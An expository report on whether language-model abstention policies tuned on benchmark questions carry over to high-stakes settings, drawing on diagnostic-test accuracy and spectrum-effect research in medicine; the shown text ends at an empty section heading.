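# Whether abstention policies learned on benchmark questions transfer to high-stakes domains

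## Abstention policies and how they are measured

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) defines abstention as any reply that refrains from answering the question directly, from a bare "I don't know" to a longer reply that points out what is missing. The paper opens with a dog's owner who tells a chatbot that the vet has prescribed prednisone, a steroid, at 5 milligrams per kilogram, and asks how much to give the dog. The dose depends on the dog's weight, which the owner has not stated, so any figure in milligrams would be a guess, and the useful reply is to ask for the weight.

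An abstention policy is a rule for when a language model should answer a question and when it should decline. Developers usually tune these policies on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions with known answers. Hospitals, law firms and laboratories then rely on the policies for different kinds of questions, where the answers aren't already known and mistakes do more harm. A policy that leads to few errors on trivia questions may lead to many more in a clinic.

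Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to knowledge. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), traces abstention to the question (which may be ambiguous or incomplete), the limits of the model's knowledge, and human values, as when a model refuses to help with something dangerous. In this report, an abstention policy covers the first two and excludes safety refusals. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, by Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), compared the two kinds of refusal in six models with 213 matched sets of prompts. Inside the models, the shift from answering to refusing pointed in much the same direction for both kinds, and the differences emerged mainly in the later layers. If a study counts refusals without sorting them, it can therefore include safety refusals in its measure of how well a model recognizes what it doesn't know.

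The distinction between would-be errors and unanswerable questions matters more for what follows. A would-be error is a question that the model would get wrong if it answered. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to reply only if it knew, and three attempts produced three different wrong dates. An unanswerable question, such as the one about the dog's weight, is one that no one could answer definitely from the information given, whatever they know. A definite answer to it also counts as wrong, but a better-informed model would get the birthday right and still could not supply the dog's weight.

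Scoring schemes do not always account for this difference. Abstention precision, one of the measures Wen and colleagues list, is the share of a model's abstentions that occur on questions the benchmark labels as calling for abstention. If the labels mark only unanswerable questions, a model's score drops when it sensibly declines an answerable one, such as the birthday question.

### Kinds of policy

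The simplest policy gives the model's draft answer a confidence score and withholds the answer if the score falls below a threshold. The score may come from the probabilities that the model assigned to the words of its answer, or from asking the model whether the answer is true. Another method samples several answers and counts how many agree, though it misses cases where the model gives the same wrong answer every time. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to a 1970 paper by Chow on when a classifier should reject a case.

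A developer can also train a separate model to predict errors. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-14B produce four candidate answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions, without changing the model itself. They then trained a selector on those 8,000 examples to tell right answers from wrong ones. The selector sees only the question and the candidate answer, and its output replaces the model's own confidence.

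A developer can guarantee a limit on the expected rate of wrong answers by setting the threshold on held-out questions, which have known answers and were not used in training. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) uses a technique called conformal risk control to do this. The developer runs the model on n such questions and counts, for each possible threshold, the wrong answers that would get through. They then take the lowest threshold at which that count plus one, divided by n plus one, is within the limit. With 999 questions and a limit of 5%, up to 49 wrong answers may get through. The guarantee applies to a new question if it is exchangeable with the held-out ones, which roughly means that it comes from the same source.

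The limit in that method applies to wrong answers as a share of all questions, including declined ones. A policy that answers one question in ten and gets half of those answers wrong would meet a 5% limit. Most users would care more about the error rate among the answers they receive, which other methods certify. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, did this for image classifiers. On the ImageNet collection of photographs, their method guaranteed with 99.9% probability that the right label would be missing from the network's five best guesses for at most 2% of the images it classified, while the network still classified almost 60% of the collection. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, apply the same kind of certificate to language models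 and call the highest error rate allowed among given answers an error budget.

The remaining option is to train the model to write "I don't know" instead of guessing. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two well-known methods. In R-Tuning, developers test the model on training questions, label those beyond its knowledge as ones to decline, and train it on the result. TruthRL trains the model with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. Neither method leaves a threshold outside the model for a user to adjust.

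### Coverage and selective error

Coverage and selective error describe how an abstention policy performs on a set of questions. Coverage is the share of questions the model answers, and selective error is the share of those answers that are wrong. When the model answers every question, coverage is 100% and the selective error is called the base error rate.

Coverage (the share of questions a model answers) and selective error (the share of those answers that are wrong) need to be read together. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, one model answers 5% of its questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. Out of 10,000 questions, the first model gives 495 correct answers and 5 wrong ones, and the second gives 7,200 correct answers and 800 wrong ones. These results don't show which model is better at judging when to abstain, because the second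 might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare policies only at equal coverage. This is easy when a policy uses a confidence threshold, because moving the threshold traces a curve of selective error against coverage, but a model trained to abstain gives only a single point.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration and discrimination are two separate measures of how good a confidence score is. A score is calibrated on a given population of questions if stated confidence matches how often the answers are correct, so about 80% of the answers scored at 80% should be right. Discrimination is how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. It is usually measured by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly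 chosen wrong one. Random scores have an expected AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking has an AUC of 1.

A model's scores can rank its answers perfectly and still be poorly calibrated. For example, a model might answer eight questions with scores from 0.98 down to 0.91 in steps of 0.01, with the four highest-scoring answers right and the other four wrong. The ranking is perfect, with an AUC of 1, but the scores average 0.945 when only half of the answers are right. A developer who has seen these results can set the threshold at 0.95 and get four answers, all correct, while one who takes the scores at face value and sets it at 0.90 gets eight answers, half of them wrong. Scores can also be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing among answers, as they would be here if every question had a score of 0.50.

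Real models' discrimination is usually decent but far from perfect. In *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026), the probability that a model assigned to the words of its own answer separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.73 to 0.86.

An experiment by Terven and colleagues shows how each property affects a policy. They scored answers to 2,000 questions from TriviaQA, a trivia benchmark, by asking the original model whether each answer was true. Combining results from thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, the raw score gave a coverage of 71.0% and a selective error of 35.7%. They then recalibrated the score on 500 other trivia questions. This changed the scores but not the order of the answers, so AUC stayed at 0.779. The Brier score, the average squared gap between stated probability and outcome (lower is better), fell from 0.314 to 0.189. At the same two thresholds,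 coverage dropped to 20.2% and selective error to 23.0%, which is a different point on the same curve of selective error against coverage.

The trained selector had an average AUC of 0.852 and reached 30.9% coverage with a selective error of 14.5%. It gave more answers and a smaller share of them were wrong, which recalibrating a score cannot achieve if the ranking stays the same.

How much calibration matters depends on how the developer picks the threshold. Geifman and El-Yaniv observe that their method needs only a coherent ranking, because it uses labeled examples to find the threshold. A developer who instead derives the threshold from how harmful a mistake would be needs the scores to be real probabilities.

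### What a wrong answer costs

Let a correct answer earn 1 point, let a wrong one cost L points, and let abstaining earn 0. If the chance of being right is p, an answer earns p − (1 − p)L on average. That is better than 0 when p(1 + L) is greater than L, so the model should answer only when

p > L/(1 + L).

If an error costs as much as a correct answer earns (L = 1), the threshold is 50%. If it costs nine times as much (L = 9), the threshold is 90%. At L = 0 the threshold vanishes and every guess is worth making, which is how most benchmarks work. Of ten popular ones that Kalai and colleagues examined in 2025, nine graded answers simply as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose that tests state a confidence target t in their instructions, along with a penalty of t/(1 − t) for errors, which is the same rule solved for L. (For a target of 0.75 the penalty should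 be 3; the paper prints 2.)

The formula can also be used to infer the error penalty implied by a model's behavior. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Google's Gemma 27B, given no instruction about a threshold, was as likely to abstain as to answer when its confidence was about 38.6%. By the rule above, that threshold would suit a setting where the penalty for an error is about 0.63 times the reward for a correct answer, which would be too low for a pharmacy.

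The rule assumes that p is accurate. Applied to the eight badly calibrated questions with L = 9, it would answer all of them and score −32, whereas abstaining on all of them would score zero. It also assumes that abstaining carries no penalty. If abstaining does harm worth A points, for example by delaying treatment, the threshold falls to (L − A)/(1 + L), which is 80% for L = 9 and A = 1. The rule also requires someone to specify L. Geifman and El-Yaniv doubt that people can do this in many applications (their example is the penalty for disengaging a self-driving system), so they fix an error limit instead.

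A 90% threshold sets the minimum confidence for each answer, while a 10% error budget limits the average error across all the answers given. With calibrated scores, a 90% threshold will usually give a selective error well under 10%, because many answers have confidence well above 90%. When L = 9, a policy with a selective error of 10% scores the same as one that never answers.

### The measures of a medical test

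An abstention policy picks out answers too risky to give, much as a medical test picks out patients who may be ill, and medicine has older terms for how well such tests work. Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, explain these terms with data on 2,162 men who had a biopsy for prostate cancer. The test is PSA density, the blood level of a prostate protein divided by the gland's volume, with 0.08 or more counted as positive. They treat the biopsy result as the truth.

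| | Significant cancer | No significant cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 489 | 1,400 | 1,889 |
| Test negative | 10 | 263 | 273 |
| Total | 499 | 1,663 | 2,162 |

Prevalence is the share of the group with the disease, here 499 of 2,162, or 23%. Sensitivity is the share of ill people who test positive, here 489 of 499, or 98%. Specificity is the share of healthy people who test negative, here 263 of 1,663, or 16%. Raising the cutoff trades sensitivity for specificity. At 0.15, sensitivity falls to 72% and specificity rises to 57%.

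Those two measures are calculated among people whose condition is already known. A patient who has a test result needs the predictive values, which are calculated among people with the same result. Of the 1,889 men who tested positive, 489 had cancer, a positive predictive value of 26%. Of the 273 who tested negative, 263 were free of it, a negative predictive value of 96%. Trevethan (2017), in *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, warns that people often confuse sensitivity with positive predictive value, and compares this mistake to reasoning that because dogs have four legs, a four-legged animal is probably a dog.

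Likelihood ratios connect the two pairs. The positive ratio is sensitivity / (1 − specificity), about 1.16 here, and the negative ratio is (1 − sensitivity) / specificity, about 0.13. A clinician multiplies the odds of disease before the test by the ratio to get the odds after it (Parikh, Parikh and colleagues, 2009, *Likelihood ratios*). Before the test the odds were 499 to 1,663, or 0.30. The test is useful mainly when it is negative, because a negative result cuts the odds to 0.04, while a positive result raises them only to 0.35, which is the same 26% probability as before.

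Predictive values depend heavily on prevalence. If 1,000 of the 2,162 men had cancer, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the positive predictive value would rise from 26% to 50%. If only 10 had it, the value would drop to about 0.5%. Monaghan and colleagues advise readers to treat sensitivity and specificity as stable "for all intents and purposes", though they mention in a parenthesis that features of the population can shift them. Trevethan takes such shifts more seriously, arguing that none of the four measures is a fixed attribute of a test and that researchers should assess a test on people similar to those it will later screen. Clinicians use the term "spectrum effect" for changes in sensitivity and specificity that come with a different mix of patients.

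A developer who tunes an abstention policy on trivia questions and then deploys it in a hospital is relying on some of these numbers staying the same when the questions change, and needs to know which ones do.

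## How a diagnostic test's accuracy changes with the patients tested

Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978), in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, reviewed a series of published investigations to learn why many tests had proved "valueless after optimistic introduction into medical practice". They found two faults that could inflate a test's sensitivity and specificity. In some studies, the people who read the test already knew the diagnosis, or the people who made the diagnosis knew the test result. Some researchers had also tried the test on too narrow a range of patients, sick or well. Blinding prevents the first fault. The second is a deeper problem because it suggests that a test may have no single sensitivity or specificity.

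The urine dipstick became the standard example. The strip changes color in the presence of nitrite, which many bacteria produce, or of an enzyme from white blood cells. In *Spectrum bias in the evaluation of diagnostic tests*, Lachs, Nachamkin and colleagues (1992) studied 366 consecutive adults at a city emergency department and walk-in clinic whose doctors had ordered a urine test to check for infection. The doctors first recorded each patient's symptoms and estimated the probability of infection. Laboratory staff who had not seen those notes then ran the dipstick and grew a culture, and the culture result served as the true diagnosis.

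Among the 107 patients whose doctors had put the probability above 50%, the dipstick had a sensitivity of 92%. Among the other 259 it was 56%, so the test missed 44% of infections in that group, compared with 8% in patients with typical symptoms. The 56% is a rough estimate with a confidence interval extending up to 79%, which would fit a group with only about twenty infected patients. The printed lower limit of 3% is probably a misprint for something near 30%. Still, even 79% is below 82%, the lower limit for the other group. Only the patients differed between the groups, since the strip, the laboratory and the definition of infection were the same.

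A published sensitivity is therefore an average over the mix of patients a study recruited, a point that *Spectrum bias: why clinicians need to be cautious* makes from a general practitioner's perspective. If three quarters of the infected patients in a dipstick study had typical symptoms, the two figures above would give an overall sensitivity of 83%. If only one quarter had them, it would be 65%. Lachs and colleagues thought that such differences might explain why earlier dipstick studies had disagreed.

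The change in a diagnostic test's accuracy with the patients tested is called spectrum bias. Mulherin and Miller (2002), in *Spectrum bias or spectrum effect?*, proposed the term "spectrum effect" instead and urged researchers to publish separate estimates for different groups of patients. The argument for the new term is that a bias is a departure from the true value, whereas an estimate of 92% may well be correct for patients with typical symptoms and become wrong only when someone applies it to other patients.

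### Why errors gather near the cutoff

In *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) explain the effect with two facts. The first is that many diseases lie on a continuum. For instance, a person has diabetes if their fasting blood glucose is 7.0 millimoles per liter or more, but there is no natural gap in the population at 7.0. The second is that tests have errors, because instruments are imprecise, people read images differently, and other conditions can raise the same marker.

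A measurement error changes a diagnosis only if it moves the reading across the cutoff. If the cutoff for diabetes is a glucose of 7.0, someone with a true glucose of 7.1 will often get a reading below it, while someone with a true glucose of 12 almost never will. The test's sensitivity therefore depends on the share of people with the disease who are close to the cutoff. Suppose a test misclassifies 40% of the people close to the cutoff and no one else. If 10 of every 100 people with diabetes at a hospital clinic are that close, the test misses 4 of them and its sensitivity is 96%. In a screening program for people without symptoms, perhaps 50 of every 100 people with diabetes are that close, so the same test misses 20 and its sensitivity is 80%. Specificity likewise depends on the share of healthy people who are just below the cutoff.

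A test's sensitivity and specificity would stay the same across groups of patients if the disease were either present or absent, with no degrees in between, and the test were equally likely to misclassify the sick and the healthy. Usher-Smith and colleagues think these assumptions rarely hold.

The researchers ran two simulations to see how much the accuracy figures could change. In one, patients' true values follow a single bell curve, disease begins at a value of 7, and prevalence changes because the whole curve shifts. As the curve shifts up, a larger share of the sick have values well above 7, which raises sensitivity, and a larger share of the healthy have values just below 7, which lowers specificity. Over the range of prevalence tested, sensitivity and specificity varied by about 30 percentage points and the likelihood ratios by a factor of ten.

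The other simulation has two humps, with most healthy people well below 7 and most sick people well above it. Prevalence changes with the relative size of the humps, but few people are near the cutoff at any prevalence. When 20% of the population is sick, the test has a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 99%, compared with 85% and 95% in the single bell curve at the same prevalence. A positive result means a 96% chance of disease in the population with two humps and an 81% chance in the other. Since prevalence is the same in both, the gap comes from the number of people near the cutoff.

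Real studies produce two humps whenever they recruit the sick from one place and the healthy from another. Usher-Smith and colleagues illustrate this with an invented general practitioner, Dr B, who is considering a new test for bacterial infection in patients with coughs and sore throats. About 10% of such patients in Dr B's practice have one. One published report compared 40 infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 patients from its orthopedic clinic, and found that the test's sensitivity and specificity were both 97%. At those rates, if Dr B tested 1,000 patients, 97 of the 100 infected patients would test positive, along with 27 of the 900 others, so a positive result would mean a 78% chance of infection.

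A second report evaluated the same test in the general population, where prevalence was also 10%, and found a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. At those rates, 72 infected and 72 uninfected people out of 1,000 patients would test positive, so a patient with a positive result has a 50% chance of being infected. Dr B used the practice's own prevalence in both calculations, as textbooks recommend, but this adjusts only for how many patients are infected, not for what kind of patients they are.

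The example may overstate the gap somewhat. Its 92% specificity fits poorly with the bell-curve simulation it is supposedly based on, where specificity is already 95% at a prevalence of 20% and rises as prevalence falls. With a specificity of 95%, Dr B would calculate from the second report that the patient has a 62% chance of infection. That is still far enough below 78% to matter to a doctor deciding whether to prescribe antibiotics.

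### Severity, look-alikes and referral

A test's sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom it detects, so it depends on how severe their disease is. *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, a textbook chapter, compares iron-deficiency anemia in Tanzania and the United States. The condition is more common in Tanzania and probably more severe, so pallor or a low red-cell count should detect a larger share of the cases there.

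Higher prevalence does not always mean more severe disease, though. Where doctors screen widely for prostate cancer with a blood test, they find more of it, and many of the additional tumors are too small to feel. Prevalence is therefore higher, but a physical examination is less sensitive. A rise in prevalence alone is not enough to predict whether sensitivity will rise or fall.

A test's accuracy also depends on where researchers draw the line between sick and well. The chapter describes a study that tested for narrowed leg arteries by measuring the drop in oxygen at the skin during exercise. When the researchers counted an artery as diseased at 50% blockage or more, the test had a sensitivity of 73% and a specificity of 83%. When they raised the threshold to 70%, sensitivity was 86% and specificity 76%. The change moved people with moderate blockages from the sick group, where the test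 tended to miss them, to the healthy group, where it tended to raise false alarms.

A test's specificity depends on what other conditions the people without the disease have. In *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, Kohn, Carpenter and Newman (2013) discuss a study that tested for acute heart failure in emergency patients who were short of breath. The test measured BNP, a hormone that rises when the heart is under strain. Of the 842 patients who did not have acute heart failure, 72 had a chronically weak left ventricle but were breathless for another reason, such as bronchitis. Their BNP averaged 346 picograms per milliliter, compared with 110 in the other 770. At a cutoff of 100, the test's specificity was 76%. Kohn and colleagues calculate that it would have been about 82% without those 72 patients. Excluding them would have made the study less useful,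 because emergency doctors have to assess such patients too.

A small drop in specificity can also mean a large increase in false alarms. The textbook chapter reworks a study of prenatal ultrasound that used a missing nasal bone at 13 weeks as the sign of Down syndrome. The bone was missing in 129 of 5,223 fetuses with normal chromosomes, a specificity of 97.5%. But the researchers had excluded 295 fetuses with other chromosomal abnormalities, 95 of which also lacked the bone. Counting them among the fetuses without Down syndrome lowers specificity only to 95.9% but raises false positives from 129 to 224.

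Referral changes which patients are tested, both among those who have the disease and among those who don't. A general practitioner refers patients with symptoms or risk factors and reassures the rest, so a specialist sees more advanced disease and more healthy people with something that resembles it. A test developed in a hospital will therefore usually lose sensitivity and gain specificity when general practitioners use it for screening. Usher-Smith and colleagues also describe the reverse case. When doctors take a diabetes test designed for people without symptoms and use it mainly on patients they already suspect of having diabetes, they should expect higher sensitivity and lower specificity than the original study reported.

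### Clear cases and healthy controls

Differences caused by referral reflect how medicine works, but others come from how researchers pick their subjects. In a case-control study, researchers recruit people known to have the disease and, separately, people known not to have it. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021) note in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* that this tends to select the sickest patients and the healthiest controls, which raises both sensitivity and specificity. These are also the people who least need a test. Montori, Wyer and colleagues remark in *Tips for learners of evidence-based medicine* that a doctor has no use for a test when the disease is obvious or too unlikely to consider.

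Pavlou and colleagues cite a review of 184 accuracy studies in which case-control designs led to a threefold overestimate of the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the positive likelihood ratio divided by the negative one. That inflates sensitivity and specificity by much less than threefold. If both were really 80%, they would each appear to be about 87%, and the test's error rate would appear to be 13% instead of 20%.

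Researchers can produce the same inflation without recruiting separate groups, by dropping patients who are hard to classify. Kohn and colleagues suspect that this happened in two studies of a quick bedside ultrasound for blood clots in the leg. Those studies enrolled patients when it was convenient, 146 in all, and found a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 95%. A third study enrolled 183 consecutive patients and made the operator choose between positive and negative even when the image was unclear. It found a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 89%. Kohn and colleagues only assume that the first two studies left out unclear scans, and the operators' skill could also have differed.

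Einhauser, Peterhoff and colleagues (2021) isolate the effect of such exclusions in *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests*, a study of antibody tests for the virus that causes COVID-19. The blood samples came from randomly selected residents of Tirschenreuth, a German county with a severe early outbreak. The researchers used 856 of these samples, about half of them positive on at least one antibody test, and weighted the results to represent all 4,185 participants with complete data. They treated the result of a neutralization assay as the true answer. This assay measures how far a sample can be diluted and still stop a harmless stand-in for the virus from infecting cells. A value of 20 or more counted as positive.

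Einhauser and colleagues then removed all 241 samples with neutralization values between 1 and 100, which left 615 that were clearly negative or strongly positive. They had chosen those limits in advance and ran the analysis once, so they did not search for the most striking result. The remaining samples resemble those test developers had in early 2020, when positive blood came largely from patients with symptoms, some in hospital, and negative blood dated from before the pandemic.

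| Antibody test | Sensitivity, all 856 samples | Sensitivity, 615 clear samples | Sensitivity stated by the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roche, spike protein | 97.2% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Roche, nucleoprotein | 93.9% | 100% | 98.8% |
| The team's own test (IgG) | 89.2% | 98.2% | 96% |
| YHLO | 85.3% | 95.9% | 97.3% |

Every test's sensitivity appeared to improve when the intermediate samples were excluded, and the weaker tests improved most. The YHLO test missed about 15 of every 100 positive samples with the intermediate samples included, and about 4 without them. The inflated figures are close to those the developers had published. Specificity hardly changed. It was already about 99% or higher for these four tests, presumably because most people who had never been exposed to the virus had no antibodies that a test could mistake for antibodies to it. A narrow choice of subjects can therefore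 badly distort one of the two measures without much affecting the other.

### How large the effect is across many tests

Individual examples show that the effect exists, but researchers may have chosen them because they are striking. Surveys of many tests give a better idea of its usual size. For *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2006), Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues searched four databases for systematic reviews of test accuracy published between January 1999 and April 2002. A later analysis used 23 meta-analyses from that collection, each pooling the studies of a single test, with 416 studies in total. The analysts left out case-control studies, where the researchers set the prevalence themselves, and estimated how each test's sensitivity and specificity varied with the prevalence in the study.

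In 8 of the 23 meta-analyses, sensitivity or specificity varied with prevalence by more than chance would readily explain. The estimated change between the studies with the lowest and highest prevalence ranged from 0 to 40 percentage points, depending on the test. On average, specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each percentage point that prevalence rose. Sensitivity showed no consistent trend.

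CT scanning for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, had one of the largest changes in accuracy. As prevalence rose from 25% to 82%, estimated sensitivity rose from 69% to 98% and specificity fell from 97% to 58%. Suppose a patient has a 30% chance of an embolism before the scan. After a positive result, a doctor would put the chance at 89% using the likelihood ratio for a prevalence of 30%, but at 73% using the ratio from a study where prevalence was 57%.

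A much larger survey ten years later covered 6,909 studies from 552 meta-analyses in the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews, again excluding case-control studies. The researchers divided the studies within each meta-analysis into four groups by prevalence and adjusted for the type of disease, the type of test, the setting and the risk of bias. The odds that a test would detect a sick person were 1.47 times as high in the highest-prevalence group as in the lowest, and the odds that it would clear a healthy person were 0.47 times as high. A test with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% in the lowest-prevalence group would therefore have a sensitivity of about 85% and a specificity of about 81% in the highest.

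Both surveys found that specificity falls as prevalence rises, but they disagree about sensitivity. The most likely reason is that the smaller survey, with 416 studies, could easily miss a modest trend in sensitivity, particularly because its typical study had fewer sick people than healthy ones and so measured sensitivity less precisely. The trend in sensitivity may also be weaker than the trend in specificity. Higher prevalence sometimes goes with more severe disease, as with anemia in Tanzania, and sometimes with milder disease, as with prostate cancer under screening, so the effects on sensitivity would partly cancel in an average. The larger survey's result fits the bell-curve simulation, in which sensitivity rises and specificity falls as the population gets sicker.

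Neither survey shows that prevalence causes these changes. It could hardly do so directly, because sensitivity is measured only among the sick and specificity only among the healthy, so adding more sick people of the same kind would change neither. Leeflang, Bossuyt and Irwig, in *Sensitivity and specificity do vary with disease prevalence*, treat a difference in prevalence as a sign that two studies differ in their patients or methods. The possible reasons they list include severity, referral, several artifacts of study design, and the expectations of the people who read the test, who may judge differently if they believe the disease is common.

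One of those artifacts could produce the whole pattern. Suppose that a new test is perfect, but that the reference standard, the method researchers use to establish the true diagnosis, wrongly labels 5% of healthy people as sick. Out of 1,000 people with a true prevalence of 10%, the reference standard labels 145 as sick, and the new test detects only the 100 who really are, so its sensitivity appears to be 69%. At a prevalence of 50%, the same calculation gives 95%. If the reference standard instead misses some sick people, the new test's specificity appears to fall as prevalence rises. The surveys can't separate the effects of such errors from real differences between patients. Their averages therefore measure how much reported accuracy varies from study to study, and the spectrum effect may account for only part of that variation.

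Reviewers have rarely examined the spectrum effect. Of the 92 Cochrane reviews in the larger survey, 14 discussed it as a possible influence on accuracy, and 7 compared results at different levels of prevalence.

### Whether the effect changes clinical decisions

A doctor acts on the probability of disease after the test, which depends on the likelihood ratios. Goehring, Perrier and Morabia (2003), in *Spectrum bias*, argue that much of the spectrum effect does not carry over to this probability. They keep both of the disputed terms, but call a spectrum effect a spectrum bias only if it distorts this probability and so could mislead the doctor.

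Their measure of bias is the likelihood ratio in a subgroup divided by the likelihood ratio in all patients. If a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 6 overall but 3 in elderly patients, the measure is 0.5. A doctor who applied the overall ratio to an elderly patient with a positive result would overstate the odds of disease by a factor of two, whatever the odds were before the test.

Goehring and colleagues applied the measure to 15 published examples and discussed three in detail. They found spectrum bias in the urine dipstick, between patients at low and high risk, and in electrocardiograms used to detect a thickened heart muscle, between people of different body mass. They found none in exercise electrocardiography for coronary heart disease when they divided the patients by age, sex or other illnesses. Their explanation is that sensitivity and specificity usually move in opposite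 directions from one group to another, so the likelihood ratios stay much the same. They conclude that spectrum effects are common and spectrum biases less so.

The arithmetic supports them only in part. If sensitivity rises from 60% to 90% while specificity falls from 90% to 85%, the positive likelihood ratio is 6 in both groups, and a positive result means the same thing in each. The negative ratio meanwhile drops from 0.44 to 0.12, so a negative result is far more reassuring in one group than in the other. This is unavoidable for any test that carries information. Solving the formulas for the two ratios together gives

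specificity = (LR₊ − 1) / (LR₊ − LR₋),

where LR₊ and LR₋ are the positive and negative ratios. The pair of ratios fixes specificity, and with it sensitivity, so if either measure changes, at least one of the ratios has to change too. What Goehring and colleagues describe can hold exactly for one of the two results, or roughly for both when the changes are small.

Even for a positive result, the likelihood ratio may not stay stable when sensitivity and specificity move in opposite directions. In the CT studies of pulmonary embolism, sensitivity rose and specificity fell, as the argument requires, but the positive likelihood ratio dropped from about 25 to about 2.4. The share of healthy people who tested positive rose fourteenfold, from 3% to 42%, and sensitivity, which started at 69%, could not rise enough to offset that. The bell-curve simulation shows a similar pattern, with tenfold changes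 in likelihood ratios.

The evidence on exercise tests for coronary disease is mixed as well. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a study of 295 patients in which a positive exercise test had a likelihood ratio of 17.0 in patients with systolic blood pressure between 100 and 140, and 3.8 in those with higher pressure. In the same study, the ratios also varied with age and sex, two of the characteristics for which Goehring and colleagues found no bias.

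Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, accepted the distinction and applied it to the Papanicolaou smear, in which a pathologist examines cells from the cervix for signs of cancer or its precursors. Of the 1,781 women studied, 1,320 had come for routine screening and 461 had come to a referral clinic after an abnormal smear. All had a colposcopy, a direct examination of the cervix, with a biopsy if anything looked abnormal. This gave a true diagnosis even for women with a negative smear. Each woman also had a test for human papillomavirus (HPV), the cause of cervical cancer.

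| Group | Prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive ratio | Negative ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine screening | 5% | 70% | 94% | 12.32 | 0.32 |
| Referral clinic | 62% | 93% | 60% | 2.34 | 0.12 |
| HPV-negative | 6% | 64% | 93% | 9.31 | 0.38 |
| HPV-positive | 53% | 95% | 76% | 4.02 | 0.07 |

Sensitivity and specificity moved in opposite directions in both comparisons, but the likelihood ratios still changed. A woman with a positive smear at routine screening had a 41% chance of disease, but a doctor who used the likelihood ratio from the referral clinic would have told her 12%. At the referral clinic, the chance of disease after a positive smear was 79%, but the ratio from routine screening would have given 95%. The sensitivity estimates for routine screening and for HPV-negative women are based on only 70 and 73 women with disease, but the gaps are too wide for small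 numbers to explain.

Goehring and colleagues were right about many of the other characteristics. In simple comparisons, smoking, education and European origin also appeared to affect the smear's accuracy. When Elie and Coste modelled all the characteristics together, these three no longer showed an effect, which suggests that they had seemed to matter only because they were linked to HPV, age or the place of examination. Age still affected sensitivity and specificity, but in the routine readings it had no separate influence on the likelihood ratios, which makes it an effect without a bias by Goehring's definitions.

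Part of the difference between the clinics came from what the pathologists knew. In routine work, they knew where a smear came from and some of the woman's history. When other pathologists read the same slides without that information, specificity at the referral clinic rose from 60% to 77%, and the positive likelihood ratios moved closer together, to 8.96 for screening and 3.90 for referral. In the models for these blinded readings, the place of examination no longer had a separate influence on the likelihood ratios, but HPV still did, and age now did too.

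## Abstention treated as a diagnostic test

Applying the clinical findings to abstention requires a counterpart for each part of a diagnostic study.

| Diagnostic test | Abstention policy |
|---|---|
| Patient | Question put to the model |
| Disease | Would-be error |
| Positive result | The model abstains |
| Negative result | The model answers |
| Prevalence | Base error rate |
| Sensitivity | Share of would-be errors on which the model abstains |
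| Specificity | Share of questions it would get right that it answers |
| Reference standard | A grade for the answer the model gave or would have given |

Treating abstention as a diagnostic test assumes it is already settled, before the policy acts, whether the model would answer a question wrongly, just as a patient either has an infection or doesn't before a urine dipstick test. It also assumes that someone can find out whether the model would be wrong without relying on the policy's decision.

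Let p be the base error rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. Out of all the questions asked, the model answers a share p(1 − Se) wrongly and a share (1 − p)Sp correctly. Coverage is the sum of the two, and

selective error = p(1 − Se) / [p(1 − Se) + (1 − p)Sp].

The share of given answers that are wrong corresponds to the share of people with a negative test result who are ill, or one minus the negative predictive value. The odds that a given answer is wrong are p/(1 − p) multiplied by the negative likelihood ratio, (1 − Se)/Sp. Someone who receives an answer is like a patient with a negative test, so the negative ratio is the one that matters to them.

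Selective error, the share of given answers that are wrong, rises when either sensitivity or specificity falls. Lower specificity raises it because withholding right answers makes the wrong ones a larger share of those that remain. Suppose 12% of answers would be wrong and the policy withholds 60% of them. If it also withholds 7% of the right answers, selective error is 5.5%. If it instead withholds 30% of the right answers, selective error is 7.2%, although the number of wrong answers given is the same.

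### A harder mix of questions

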